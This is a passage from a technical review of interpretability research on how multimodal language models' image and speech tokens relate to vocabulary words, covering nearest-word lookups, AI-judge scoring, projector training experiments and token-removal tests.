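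*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows that such controls are practical. It examines language models trained to have a particular quirk and uses an AI judge to decide which logit-lens words relate to that quirk. It also estimates a noise floor that covers chance differences in training, overlaps in vocabulary and mistakes by the judge. Mismatched images would serve the same purpose for visual tokens.

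### How 32% and 2% fit together

Fan's team found the correct COCO label for only about 2% of the visual tokens on an object. Much of the gap between 2% and 32% exists because the two figures measure different things. Even a perfect judge would count far more tokens as readable than would exactly match a label.

The 16-fold difference between 2% and 32% doesn't apply to any one model, because the 2% is for LLaVA-1.5 at the input and the 32% is an average over 15 models and all the layers that Krojer's team examined. Fan's rate in LLaVA-1.5 rises to about 10% after layer 7. The judge's average acceptance rate for the same model probably lies between 11% and 35%, the typical range for released models. Over most of the network, the judge's rate is therefore about 1 to 3.5 times Fan's.

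The scoring rules can explain the rest of the difference between 2% and 32%. A word such as "puppy" or "grass" can be right without being the label, and the judge counts many such words, along with an unknown number that match by chance. Neither percentage is the true share of meaningful visual tokens. The 2% measures how often the lookup names the labelled object, and the 32% measures how often it returns a word judged to be related to the picture.

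For LLaVA-1.5, the two studies may even agree on how many visual tokens have readable content. Fan and colleagues classify about 60% of the tokens as informative, or "alive", based on how they cluster, without using a judge. With the contextual lookup, GPT-5 rated 55–62% of tokens as readable in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL-7B. The similarity could be a coincidence, and nobody has checked whether the readable tokens are the ones Fan's team calls alive.

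There are other signs of two separate groups. At layer 16, Krojer's team plotted the cosine between each visual token and its closest caption word. In Llama 3 and Qwen2 with CLIP, the values peaked at about 0.15–0.2 and again at 0.35–0.4. The team suggests that the higher peak may represent the main content of an image and the lower one its background. Using SigLIP instead of CLIP usually produced only one peak.

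### Later measurements

The 32% figure still comes from a single team's count. Later studies have repeated parts of the evaluation or compared the nearest-word lookup with newer methods, but none of those described here rescored it with the same judge.

Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) came closest to a replication in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*. They used the same GPT-5 judge on LLaVA-NeXT-34B and three newer models: Qwen3-VL-2B, Qwen3-VL-8B and Molmo2-O-7B. For each model, they scored one patch from each of 100 COCO images at six layers. The contextual lookup again did poorly in the early and middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT-34B. This confirms the earlier measurement but not its interpretation, because hubs had caused the drop. The study is not independent of the earlier one, since Krojer worked on both.

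Feucht and colleagues compared the contextual lookup with a method they call the verbalization lens. They found the attention heads, small units within the attention step, that the model needs to read printed words in an image. They then combined the weights of these heads into one matrix, multiplied a visual token by it and applied the logit lens to the result. The judge rated this method at least roughly as good as the contextual lookup in all four models, and 40.5 percentage points better on average in LLaVA-NeXT-34B. Adding that gain to the 33–35% from the first study would give about 75%, within the range the contextual lookup reached after the hub correction.

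Another test in the same study includes a control that the judge's scores lack. For each COCO category whose name is a single token, the researchers took up to 512 images that contain the object and an equal number that don't. For each image, they recorded the highest probability assigned to the object's name at any visual token. With the verbalization lens, this probability separated the two groups almost perfectly, starting at the input to the language model. A generous judge can't explain that result. It is good evidence that visual tokens contain object names in a recoverable form before the language model processes them, even in models where simpler methods return mostly noise.

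The nearest-word lookup also scores poorly against labels in newer models. In *iLens*, Banayeeanzade, Hasani and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in tests on 14 models that accept images. A method succeeded if the right word for an object, colour, shape, attribute or relation was among the ten highest-ranked words of at least one relevant visual token. Their own method, which sends one visual token through the remaining layers while blocking attention to every other position and then reads the output, had the highest average score in every model. In Qwen3-VL-8B it scored 54.7%, against 25.1% for Patchscopes, a method that inserts the token's vector into a different prompt and lets the model continue.

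Blocking attention ensures that the word doesn't come from another patch. But the feed-forward steps still run, so a patch that encodes only "collar" might come out as "dog". The comparison therefore shows that more words can be recovered than the nearest-word lookup finds, but not that all of them were present in the visual token.

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results that conflict more directly with the high scores for the contextual lookup. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on a language model's text vectors to break each vector into a few features with written descriptions. They took the three strongest features of an image's visual tokens at each layer and asked an AI judge whether any description matched something visible. For LLaMA, the match rate stayed low at every layer, whereas Llama 3 had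 mostly scored 60–85% with the contextual lookup. The researchers conclude that alignment between images and text is not guaranteed in every language model.

The difference may arise because Llama 3's visual tokens are very long, and a sparse autoencoder, unlike the cosine, is generally sensitive to length. If so, shortening the visual tokens before running the autoencoder should raise the matching rate.

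## Speech: words that carry the meaning and words that carry the sound

The image studies had to rely on labels and judges because nobody has a complete list of the right words for an image patch. Speech comes closer to having such a list, since most listeners would agree on the transcript of a recording. The transcript's words also follow one another in time, so a researcher can compare each nearest word with what the speaker was saying at that moment.

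Like an image, speech enters a language model through an encoder and a projector. Speech researchers usually call the projector an adapter. Many systems use the encoder of Whisper, a speech recogniser from OpenAI, which produces one vector for every 20 milliseconds of sound. The projector usually shortens this sequence. It may be a small feed-forward network or a Q-Former, in which learned query vectors collect information from a stretch of sound through attention.

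Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, applied the nearest-word lookup to the projector's output in three models.

| Model | Encoder | Projector | Language model | Sound per vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | Whisper large v2 (plus one for general audio) | Q-Former | Vicuna 13B | 340 ms |
| Qwen2-Audio | Whisper large v3 | Feed-forward | Qwen2 7B | 40 ms |
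| Phi-4-Multimodal | Custom | Feed-forward | Phi-4-mini | 80 ms |

The study used 1,000 utterances in each of 12 languages: English, French, Chinese, Dutch, Hindi, Indonesian, Korean, Romanian, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Yorùbá. Alignment software marked where each word of the transcript begins and ends in the recording. A 400-millisecond word gets about ten vectors in Qwen2-Audio, five in Phi-4 and one or two in SALMONN.

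### Four tests for a nearest word

The team put each spoken word through four tests in order and kept the first verdict it earned:

1. **Transcription:** one of its nearest words is the spoken word itself.
2. **Translation:** one of them is its exact translation in this sentence.
3. **Related meaning:** one of them has a cosine of at least 0.54 with the spoken word in a separate set of multilingual word vectors.
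4. **Transliteration:** the sounds of the nearest words, read in order, include more than half the sounds of the spoken word.

At most about half of the words passed any test, depending on the model and language. For the rest, the tests detected no connection to the nearest vocabulary words.

Hubs may explain some of these failures. The team subtracted the average row of the embedding matrix from both the speech vector and the vocabulary rows before taking the cosine. This removes what the words have in common but leaves what the speech vectors have in common. In the earlier example with the dog and car patches, subtracting only the word average would leave the meaningless fragment as the dog patch's top match, with a cosine of 0.995.

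### A sentence read by its meaning

The paper's example is a French sentence, "il est mort à osaka mardi" ("he died in Osaka on Tuesday"). The paper doesn't name the model, but six vectors for six words would be consistent with SALMONN. A vector that spans two words counts toward both words.

| Spoken word | Meaning here | Nearest words | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| il | he | щё, him | Related meaning (0.68) |
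| est | (part of "died") | him | Unclear |
| mort | died | him, died | Translation |
| à | in | died, a comma | Unclear |
| osaka | Osaka | a comma, cal | Unclear |
| mardi | Tuesday | Sunday | Related meaning (0.74) |

Someone who saw only the nearest words could tell that a man had died, but would get the day wrong and miss the city. "Sunday" passes the third test easily because the names of weekdays appear in similar contexts and so have similar word vectors. It correctly narrows the word down to a day of the week, but the speaker named a different day.

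In SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio, the nearest words included translations and words with related meanings across the languages, including ones that SALMONN's developers had not trained it on. Ògúnrèmí and colleagues conclude that these projectors express meaning mostly in English form. More than 90% of SALMONN's nearest words were English whatever the spoken language, while Qwen2-Audio's also included many Chinese words. The 90% figure is weaker evidence than an exact translation such as "died" for "mort", because words drawn at random from a mostly English vocabulary would also be mostly English, and the paper gives no baseline for this.

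### A word spelled out by its sound

Phi-4's nearest words were also more than 90% English, but they were seldom translations. For the French word "mari" (husband), the nearest words were "mixtures", "aris" and "ari". These have nothing to do with marriage, but the *m* of "mixtures" followed by the *a*, *r* and *i* of "aris" sounds roughly like "mari". For the French word "possible", the nearest words were "es", "PO'", "ce'", "ce" and "base".

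These words describe how the French word sounds. An English word that sounds like part of a French one usually means something else, so a reader who took these words literally would wrongly conclude that the speech given to Phi-4 was about mixtures. A reader who knew that they represent sounds could guess part of the transcript from them.

The transliteration test is easy to pass by chance, especially when each word has many vectors. The paper's stated rule requires more than half of the sounds to match, but the paper also counts "vivez" as a match with two sounds out of four. Suppose a spoken word has four different sounds and lasts 400 milliseconds, each nearest word adds three sounds, and all sounds are drawn at random from 40 equally common ones.

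| Sounds needed, in order | Qwen2-Audio (10 vectors) | Phi-4 (5 vectors) |
|---|---|---|
| Two of four | 57% | 24% |
| Three of four | 12% | 2% |

Ògúnrèmí and colleagues saw transliteration most clearly in Phi-4, even though Qwen2-Audio has far more chances of a lucky match. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the models, though it may explain many individual matches.

The team suspects that the encoder's training determines whether the nearest words carry the meaning or the sound. Whisper was trained both to transcribe speech and to translate it into English, whereas Phi-4's encoder was trained only to transcribe. This is plausible, but only one of the three models lacks Whisper, and it also differs in its language model and training data. A proper test would attach the same language model to two encoders that differ only in whether they were trained to translate.

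### The vectors contain more than the words show

The same study measured what the vectors contain without going through the vocabulary. It tested whether simple classifiers could identify each sound and each word from the vectors, first at the encoder's output and then at the projector's. To test for meaning, it averaged the vectors of each sentence and checked whether pairs of sentences that people rate as similar also have similar averages. It measured this agreement by rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement.

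| Model | Sounds identified | Words identified | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALMONN | 84.3% → 69.7% | 52.9% → 38.8% | 0.47 → 0.63 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 84.3% → 74.2% | 78.3% → 69.7% | 0.09 → 0.13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.8% → 32.4% | 12.3% → 32.3% | 0.21 → 0.54 |

A classifier identifies sounds least well from Phi-4's vectors, and their agreement with human ratings of meaning (0.54) is four times that of Qwen2-Audio's. The paper's conclusion that Phi-4's projector does not seem to represent meaning is therefore too strong. Some of the agreement may come from sound, because sentences with similar meanings often share words. But the nearest words, which suggest that Phi-4 has the most information about sound and the least about meaning, can reflect only a small and unrepresentative part of the vector.

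They can also show nothing useful at all. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Modality Gap*, looked up the words for one sentence, "Tourism is becoming more popular in Burkina Faso", in a speech recogniser built on a small Qwen2.5 model. Its nearest words were mostly irrelevant, including code fragments such as "getColumnModel" and a long run of "instance". Its transcript got "is becoming more popular in" right and misspelled only the names and "tourism". On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, the model's word error rate was 3.78%. (This rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the transcript, so it can exceed 100%.)

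### Using the transcript as a target

A transcript also makes it possible to train the projector directly on the right words, because it already lists them in order. For images, Jiang's team had to label objects automatically before they could pull visual tokens towards words.

Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Align, Integrate, and Fire*, matched the speech vectors with the rows for the transcript's tokens, using an algorithm that finds the closest match without changing the order. They then trained the projector to reduce the distance between the two, without running the language model. Frozen language models attached to the projector repeated the speech with word error rates of 5.1% (Llama 3.1) and 3.7% (Qwen2.5) on the same audiobooks. The study reports no score for the nearest words, but most of them must have been usable as text for this to work.

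Zanon Boito, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *NAVER LABS Europe Submission to the Instruction-following 2026 Short Track*, added a loss that rewards the projector when its output is closer to the correct token than to any other in the vocabulary. With a frozen Qwen3-4B, their projector reached 14.2% on a harder mix of recordings.

Being close to the right word may not be enough for such a projector. *SpeechMapper* (Mohapatra, Zanon Boito and Calapodescu, 2026) added small random amounts to ordinary word vectors and asked Llama 3.1 to repeat the text. Adding between 0.001 and 0.009 to every entry raised the error rate only from 1.4% to 1.6%, but adding ten times as much raised it to 180%. Even with the larger amounts, the lookup might still return the right words, since it depends only on which words are nearest.

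Yang's team tried the strictest version, replacing each speech vector with its nearest row of the embedding matrix, so that the language model received only real vocabulary tokens. Trained this way, the system had a word error rate of 7.88% on the audiobooks, about twice that of the ordinary recogniser. On more varied recordings it did slightly better than the ordinary recogniser, at 43.4% against 46.1%. When the team let each vector be a mixture of many rows and trained further, the rates fell to 3.74% and 29.0%. In this version, the nearest words for the Burkina Faso sentence matched it in sound or meaning. They included "BE" and "COM" for "becoming" and a Chinese character pronounced "fay", which fits the start of "Faso".

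### Real words used as a code

A speech vector can consist entirely of word vectors and still be unreadable. In *Is Text All You Need?*, Hsu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a projector that uses learned scores to select 16 rows from the embedding matrix of Qwen2.5-7B and outputs only their weighted average. The model transcribed the audiobooks with an error rate of 3.98% and named the speaker's emotion correctly in 84.3% of test recordings.

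The selected tokens looked like unrelated word pieces, and the most frequent ones occurred in nearly every recording. The name of an emotion appeared in only 0.08% of the sets of 16. But a simple classifier given only how often the 1,000 most common tokens occurred in a recording identified the emotion 63.3% of the time, compared with 23.7% for always guessing the most common emotion.

These tokens are informative about the emotion without naming or describing it. They can show that a speaker is angry without including the word "angry", as long as anger changes which fragments the projector selects. A person reading the list would miss this, and so would a judge that looks for related words. The model also depends on the mixture of tokens in each set. Keeping only the highest-scoring token, without retraining, raised the word error rate to 337%. Yang's model worked with one token per vector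 because it was trained that way.

The design also works outside these two tasks. *ConvexLLM* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used it in a general audio model that scored 75.36 on VoiceBench, a test of spoken questions and instructions, ahead of the ten open models in the comparison.

### Words heard and words inferred

Researchers can also use a transcript to separate what the speaker said from what the language model added, because a word missing from the transcript was not spoken. They can't do this with image labels, which may omit things that are in the picture.

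*Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applies this method to the inner layers, rather than the input, of models that handle speech as a sequence of discrete sound units mixed with text. In a model based on Llama 3.2, about 62% of spoken words appeared among the top ten candidates with the logit lens, and 69% with the contextual lookup. A word counted if it appeared there at any layer and at any moment while it was being spoken. This rule is lenient, but other words of similar frequency did much worse under it.

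The logit lens also found "London" for the spoken prompt "The capital of the United Kingdom is", although nobody had said the word. Across the prompts with a known answer, the unspoken answer was among its top ten in about 42% of cases.

Even a perfect match with the transcript can't show how the model uses a word. In both SALMONN and Phi-4, over 90% of the nearest words are English. Asked to transcribe French, SALMONN wrote French only 12% of the time and sometimes translated instead, turning "ne marche plus" into "no longer works". Phi-4 wrote French every time, with a word error rate of 22%, so English nearest words don't predict that a model will answer in English.

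A model can also have information about the right sound at the right time and still answer poorly. In *From Semantics to Readout*, Ma, Sang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni when particular sounds occur in a clip, and used a version of the contextual lookup to find the audio vectors closest to each sound's name. Vectors matching the sound appeared at much the same times before extra training as after it. But before training, the times in the model's answers overlapped with the correct ones by only 0.37 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training the language model on the task, with the encoder and projector frozen, raised this to 0.68. They attribute the improvement mainly to later layers becoming better at reading the information.

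## What retraining shows about when readable words appear

Comparing finished models can't show why only some return readable words, because their encoders, language models and training data all differ. Retraining a single model with one change at a time comes closer to showing the cause. Krojer and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B and CLIP, scoring every version with the contextual lookup and the GPT-5 judge. They also tried such changes with the plain nearest-word lookup but left those results out of the paper, so the figures below apply to the plain lookup only by analogy.

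In the standard version, CLIP and OLMo stay frozen while a three-layer projector trains for 12,000 steps on eight images at a time. The captions average 167 words.

| What changed | Readable visual tokens | Change in points | Top-five words shared with the standard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (standard version) | 72.3% | | |
| Random seed | 72.7% | +0.4 | 2.5 |
| Linear projector | 72.1% | −0.2 | 2.1 |
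| Only the first sentence of each caption | 69.8% | −2.5 | 1.8 |
| OLMo trained as well | 77.8% | +5.5 | 1.9 |
| Top-or-bottom task instead of captions | 38.1% | −34.2 | 0.0 |
| Top-or-bottom task, OLMo trained as well | 42.1% | −30.2 | 0.0 |

Small differences in this table may mean nothing. When the team reran the standard version, readability fell from 75.1% halfway through training to 71.3% at the end, a bigger change than shortening the captions produced.

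The linear projector is a single matrix, which can rotate and stretch CLIP's feature vectors but can't sort them into groups. The arrangement that puts visual tokens near fitting words must therefore largely exist in CLIP's features already.

Readability rose when OLMo was trained along with the projector, but only by slightly more than the fluctuation in the rerun. It could have fallen, because some of OLMo's weights might have specialised in images, which would have made word-like vectors from the projector less necessary. The rise counts against the idea that projectors produce word-like vectors only because a frozen language model cannot process anything else.

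### A new seed, different words

The random seed sets the projector's starting weights and the selection of training data. Using a different seed did not change readability, but it replaced half of the words. For the dog on the lawn, one run might return "dog, fur, collar, brown, puppy" and another "dog, fur, terrier, tan, ears".

Chance does not explain the words that stayed, since the versions trained on the top-or-bottom task shared none with the standard version. The matches were also quite exact, with an average of 2.2 of the five neighbours coming from the same stored caption, even though the collection holds up to 20 contexts for each word at each layer. Krojer and colleagues describe the words that changed as "still highly similar concepts", but they give no score for the similarity.

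The number of shared words may vary a lot around the average of 2.5 out of five. If the 28% of tokens that the judge found unreadable never matched, the readable ones would share about 3.5 words on average. Some patches may also keep all five words while others lose all of them.

A returned word describes where one trained projector happened to put a patch, so readers shouldn't treat it as the one meaning of the input. The photograph, CLIP and OLMo are the same in both runs. Only the projector's vector differs, so "terrier" may be a correct reading of one vector and "puppy" of the other. Words that appear under several seeds are safer to rely on, but developers usually release a single trained model, so users can't check this without retraining the projector themselves.

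Changing only the seed leaves 2.5 shared words out of a possible five, which is a baseline for the other rows. The linear projector leaves 2.1, so replacing three layers with one matrix changes the words only slightly more than retraining with a new seed does.

### When the words arrive

For the rerun, the team saved the projector at several points in training.

| Training step | Images seen | Readable, layers 0–1 | Readable, layers 2–31 | Average |
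|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 13.3% | 11.3% | 11.7% |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 67.0% | 17.0% | 28.1% |
| 6,000 | 48,000 | 75.4% | 75.0% | 75.1% |
| 12,000 | 96,000 | 71.0% | 71.4% | 71.3% |

After 8,000 images, most visual tokens were readable as they entered OLMo, but few were still readable in its deeper layers. Krojer and colleagues infer that the alignment forms at the input and spreads to the deeper layers later. But OLMo was frozen, so its layers can't have learned anything between steps 1,000 and 6,000, and the projector must have started to produce vectors that stay readable as they pass through those layers.

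One possible reason is that the projector's output vectors grew longer during training, since the layers change the direction of long vectors less. Readability at layer 24 would then come mostly from the projector's output, with little added by OLMo. The team doesn't report vector lengths for the checkpoints, but they would be easy to measure.

*LangBridge* (Liao, Niu and colleagues, 2025) reports a small set of readings from the plain lookup, showing the words nearest to an ordinary projector's output after 100, 1,000 and 2,000 steps and again after instruction tuning. For a picture of apples, "numerous" changed to "five" and "Arts" to "Green Apple". For a sunset scene with a poem, "We Plat" changed to "Shakespeare".

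They conclude that the projector gradually learns to place visual tokens near related words. Two pictures are too few to establish that, and their sorting of the words is questionable, since they class "numerous" as meaningless although it fits a bunch of apples. The timing can't confirm the figures for OLMo either. If they used their usual 256 images per step, they took their first reading after 25,600 images, more than three times as many as OLMo's projector had seen at step 1,000.

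### Tasks with few possible answers

Changing the task caused by far the largest drop. When the model had to answer only "top" or "bottom" to questions such as "Where is the dog?", the readable visual tokens matched only a few generic words. Krojer and colleagues conclude that readable words require a language-based task such as captioning.

It is less clear what the projector learned from the location task. Answering properly requires information about which patches show the dog. If the model answered well, that information reached OLMo in an unreadable form. But the model may have mostly guessed from the question (the sky is usually at the top), in which case training did little to make the projector convey information about objects. The model's accuracy would help decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

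The team's earlier experiment with colour grids did not have this ambiguity, because the task was to name the colours. Even so, the plain lookup found fewer fitting words in the grids than it later did in photographs.

The small number of possible answers may explain both failures. With a handful of colours, a projector needs only a handful of signals that the language model can tell apart. Any direction that leads to "red" in the output will do, even if it isn't near the word "red". Long captions use thousands of words, many of them rarely, and learning a separate signal for each would take far more examples. A projector that follows the language model's existing arrangement of words could handle all of them with one rule. Training on grids with 5, 50 and 500 kinds of object would test this conjecture. Krojer's team leaves open how simple the training data can be.

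An experiment on unfamiliar objects gives the conjecture some support. In *Prompt the Unseen*, Jung, Yu and Shim (2025) trained a linear projector between a frozen CLIP and a frozen Llama 3.2 3B to name the object in a marked box. They trained it on 1,780 kinds of object and held back another 1,246. Given four possible names, the model chose correctly 84.2% of the time for the trained kinds and 74.2% for the held-back kinds.

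The second figure is 88% of the first, or 83% after subtracting from both the 25% expected from guessing. With Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest language model Jung and colleagues tried, the ratio was 79%, or 69% after the same subtraction. A separate code for each trained object could not produce this result, because the projector would have had no code for the new objects. Jung and colleagues also found that a wider variety of labels in training was a key factor in how well the projector handled new objects. Their study supports a general rule but doesn't show that such a rule makes visual tokens readable, because they didn't look up any nearest words.

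### Why ClipCap's prefixes were unreadable

The readable words from frozen models seem to contradict an older result, though the two studies differ in many ways. In *ClipCap*, Mokady, Hertz and Bermano (2021) could read their prefix vectors when they trained GPT-2 but not when they kept it frozen.

| | ClipCap with frozen GPT-2 | Frozen models of Krojer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What CLIP supplies | One summary vector per image | One vector per patch |
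| Projector | Eight-layer transformer with ten learned constants | Three-layer feed-forward network |
| Language model | GPT-2 large | OLMo-7B, Llama 3 8B or Qwen2-7B |
| Text before the caption | None | An instruction |
| Captions | Mostly one short sentence | 167 words on average |
| Reading | One word per vector, shown as examples | Five words per vector, scored by a judge |

Short captions are unlikely to be the cause, since they lowered OLMo's result by only 2.5 points, at least under the contextual lookup. The language model could well be the cause, because the plain lookup worked far worse on the frozen Qwen2 models than on the frozen OLMo ones, and GPT-2 may resemble Qwen2 in this respect. The way of reading matters too, because checking one word per vector gives fewer chances of a match than checking five.

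The missing instruction may be another cause. ClipCap's developers attribute the unreadable words to the prefix having to steer GPT-2 as well as describe the picture, and a written instruction could have done some of the steering.

Mokady and colleagues also trained the other two combinations of projector and language model, but printed nearest words only for the two versions they recommend. The scores below are for captions of COCO images and use CIDEr, which compares a caption with several written by people.

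| Projector | GPT-2 frozen | GPT-2 trained |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with constants | 113.1 (unreadable) | 109.8 (no readings given) |
| Feed-forward network | 92.4 (no readings given) | 108.4 (readable) |

The nearest words would be most useful for the bottom left version, which pairs a frozen language model with a simple projector, as Krojer's models do. If its prefixes were readable, ClipCap's unreadable prefixes would be due to the transformer rather than the freezing. Until someone checks, ClipCap is poor evidence that freezing a language model makes its inputs unreadable, and the nine newer models show that it doesn't always do so.

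### Pulling patches towards their labels

In all of these experiments, closeness to words was a by-product of training. Jiang and colleagues instead trained for it directly with their patch loss, which sharply raised the cosine similarity between an object's visual tokens and its label. The patch loss also raised their localisation score, which measures the overlap between an object's true region and the patches closest to its label, from 0.142 to 0.279.

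The higher cosine is weak evidence because the loss rewards it directly. A projector could achieve part of the increase by moving all visual tokens towards a direction the labels share. The localisation score is better evidence, since a shift shared by all patches can't help distinguish the dog's patches from the lawn's.

The team used the extra loss only in the first training stage and then gave the model the same instruction tuning as LLaVA-1.5. The finished models differed on tests that the loss doesn't measure directly:

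| Test | Ordinary training | With patch loss | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the described object, mean of eight tests (Vicuna-7B) | 51.7% | 59.9% | 16% |
| Answering questions about images, mean of four tests (Vicuna-7B) | 58.1% | 60.6% | 4% |
| Finding the described object, with Llama 3.1 8B | 60.7% | 62.4% | 3% |
| Finding the described object, with another type of projector | 52.9% | 55.0% | 4% |

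The first row shows an improvement in grounding of 8.3 percentage points, which the team reports as "16%". This gain may be unusually large, because the same training loss added only about two points with a different language model or projector. About half of the gain in question answering comes from one test, OKVQA, which requires outside knowledge. On broader tests of instruction following, most scores rose slightly and one fell slightly.

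The improvement is hard to credit to readable words. Three other AI models supplied the labels and outlines for the 558,000 training images, which gave the projector information about where objects are. An ordinary projector never gets this information, and it alone could help a model find objects. A fair control would assign each label an arbitrary fixed vector and pull patches towards that. The projector would learn the same outlines, but its nearest words would be nonsense. If grounding improved as much, closeness to real words would not explain the improvement.

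Jiang and colleagues themselves worry that pulling patches towards words could remove information. A label is much coarser than a patch, and every patch of the dog moves towards the same "dog" whether it shows an ear or a paw. They measured how evenly the vectors spread over the available directions, using von Neumann entropy:

H = −Σⱼ λⱼ log λⱼ

Here λⱼ is the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along direction j. Entropy was 4.84 before projection, 2.04 after the ordinary projector and 1.00 after the projector trained with the patch loss. With natural logarithms, these values correspond to about 126, 8 and 3 equally used directions.

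The team interprets the fall in entropy as the removal of redundant detail. But the formula doesn't subtract the average vector, so a large component shared by all visual tokens would also lower the entropy, even if no detail were removed. The better test scores suggest that any lost detail was not essential for those tasks, but detail that matters for other tasks may have been lost.

### Projectors built from word vectors

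A more drastic approach is to let the projector output only mixtures of word vectors, as some of the speech models do. For each patch, it computes a weight pᵢ for every word i and outputs

visual token = Σᵢ pᵢ eᵢ

where eᵢ is the word's row in the embedding matrix. A researcher can then read the weights directly instead of searching for neighbours.

*AlignVLM* (Masry, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) used this design for scanned documents, and Liao's team used it for general images with a shared vocabulary of 19,200 frequent words. Performance mostly did not drop.

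| Test | Language model | Ordinary projector | Word-vector projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine document tests, average (Masry and colleagues) | Llama 3.2 3B | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| GQA, questions about photographs (Liao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 63.2 | 64.0 |
| MME, perception and reasoning (Liao and colleagues) | Llama 3 8B | 1,736 | 1,775 |
| GQA (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 62.7 | 62.9 |
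| MME (Liao and colleagues) | Qwen2.5 7B | 1,939 | 1,874 |

The document model's advantage may come from its projector's size and starting values rather than from the words themselves. The projector uses a matrix of nearly 400 million numbers to give each of 128,000 vocabulary tokens a weight, and this matrix starts as a copy of the language model's output matrix. The ordinary projector is far smaller and starts from random numbers.

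Masry and colleagues also added random noise to the encoder's features. The ordinary model lost 25.5 points and theirs lost 1.7. They attribute the smaller loss to keeping visual tokens among the word vectors, but their projector also includes normalisation steps that the simple one lacks, which could account for some of the difference.

The words with the most weight weren't always good descriptions. Commas and full stops, for example, had high weights for blank areas of a page. The researchers suggest that the model reuses punctuation for white space because both separate parts of a text. Someone who noticed this pattern could still use it to find the margins, much as certain word fragments indicate a speaker's emotion in one of the speech models.

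To measure how concentrated the weights are, the paper averages them over all patches in 100 documents. The highest average for any token was 0.0118, and the paper concludes that the projector spreads its weight over many words because a few words can't capture a patch. The average can't show this, because it could be the same if every patch had all its weight on a single token and that token was the comma for 1.18% of patches. For the explanation to hold, the maximum weight within individual patches would have to be low.

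Liao and colleagues have better evidence that the weights are meaningful outside the model they were trained with. They trained a projector with Qwen2-0.5B, kept its word weights and replaced Qwen's word vectors with those of Llama 3 8B. After the usual instruction tuning, the combination scored 64.1 on GQA, against 63.2 for an ordinary projector trained with Llama from the start. If the weights were meaningful only in Qwen, they should not have transferred so well. But the tuning used 665,000 examples, and could have made up for weights that transferred poorly. Repeating the transfer with the words shuffled would show how much the tuning contributed.

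It is also unclear how tightly Liao's design ties a visual token to words. The paper calls the weights a probability distribution, but its formula has no step that makes them positive or makes them sum to 1. Without those constraints, the mixtures could reach almost any vector, and the projector would be no more constrained than an ordinary one.

### Does imposed readability show understanding?

When a projector is trained only on captions, a fitting word near a visual token is evidence of how the encoder, projector and language model work together. But if the loss directly trains the token to be near that word, finding it there mainly confirms that the training succeeded.

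A readable word that appears after retraining can be irrelevant to the model's answers. Suppose the vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 0), a patch of fur is (0.1, 0, 1), and the language model recognises dogs only by the third entry. The patch has a cosine of 0.10 with "dog". If training with a patch loss adds 1.5 to the patch's first entry, the cosine rises to 0.85 and the lookup returns "dog", but the language model still relies on the third entry, which is unchanged.

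Real models probably don't separate the two so completely, since a language model trained on text does respond to the direction of "dog". But the reading alone can't show how much it responds. The same limit applies to projectors that output mixtures of word vectors, because the language model may respond to an unusual mixture in a way that doesn't depend on what the individual words normally mean.

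Better performance is stronger evidence, provided that the extra training did not help in any other way. The speech projector that Issam and colleagues trained comes closest to meeting this condition. It learned only from the word vectors of the transcripts, yet frozen language models could repeat most of the speech correctly. Those models could not adapt to a new code, so they must have responded to the vectors largely as they do to ordinary words. Nobody has run the same test on images using only Jiang's patch loss, without captions or instruction tuning.

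## Do the words predict what the model does?

To find out whether a nearby word is related to the model's answers, researchers have to change the input and see whether the answers change. Most such experiments have removed tokens. A few have changed what a vector does while keeping its nearest words fixed, or have worked backwards from a word to an image.

### Sink, dead and alive tokens

Fan and colleagues began by grouping LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens without using any words. Within each COCO photograph, they put tokens in the same cluster if they had a cosine of at least 0.9 with a common anchor token. They then compared the clusters of different photographs, and found that several lay in almost exactly the same place whatever the picture showed. This gave them three groups:

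- Sink tokens, roughly 10% of the total, are nearly identical in every image. Some have unusually long vectors in CLIP, and their average lies nearest to the fragment "igh". Others attract a lot of attention inside the language model from its second layer on, and their average lies nearest to "jav".
- Dead tokens, about 30%, are also nearly identical in every image but attract little attention, less than 8% for the whole group in any layer. Their nearest words are mostly punctuation and bits of syllables.
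- Alive tokens, about 60%, are all the others. They differ from one image to the next.

The team then deleted tokens from the input and ran the model on twelve sets of test questions.

| Tokens removed | General questions | Reading text | Finding a described object | Avoiding hallucination | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.7 | 36.9 | 54.0 | 61.1 | 52.7 |
| All sink tokens | 58.6 | 37.2 | 54.1 | 61.3 | 52.8 |
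| All dead tokens | 58.7 | 37.1 | 57.7 | 61.2 | 53.7 |
| As many alive tokens as there are dead ones | 57.2 | 34.3 | 48.5 | 60.2 | 50.1 |

Fan's team used the lookup itself to find the sinks, and removed the tokens that matched "igh" or "jav". A meaningless word did predict that the token was unnecessary. But a vector that is the same in every photograph carries no information about any particular one, so comparing vectors across images would have led to the same prediction without any words.

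Nearly all of the gain from removing dead tokens comes from finding described objects, where the score rose by 3.7 points. The other three scores rose by at most 0.2 points. In the last row, the model keeps 95% of its average score even after about 173 of some 346 alive tokens are removed. If the model can lose half of its informative tokens and still score nearly as well, we can't learn much about its answer from the reading of any single token.

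Fan and colleagues call this structure consistent "across models" in their conference abstract, but their supplement supports that only for the two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. The newer models they checked lack these repetitive clusters, so searching for "igh" can't find the dispensable tokens in those models.

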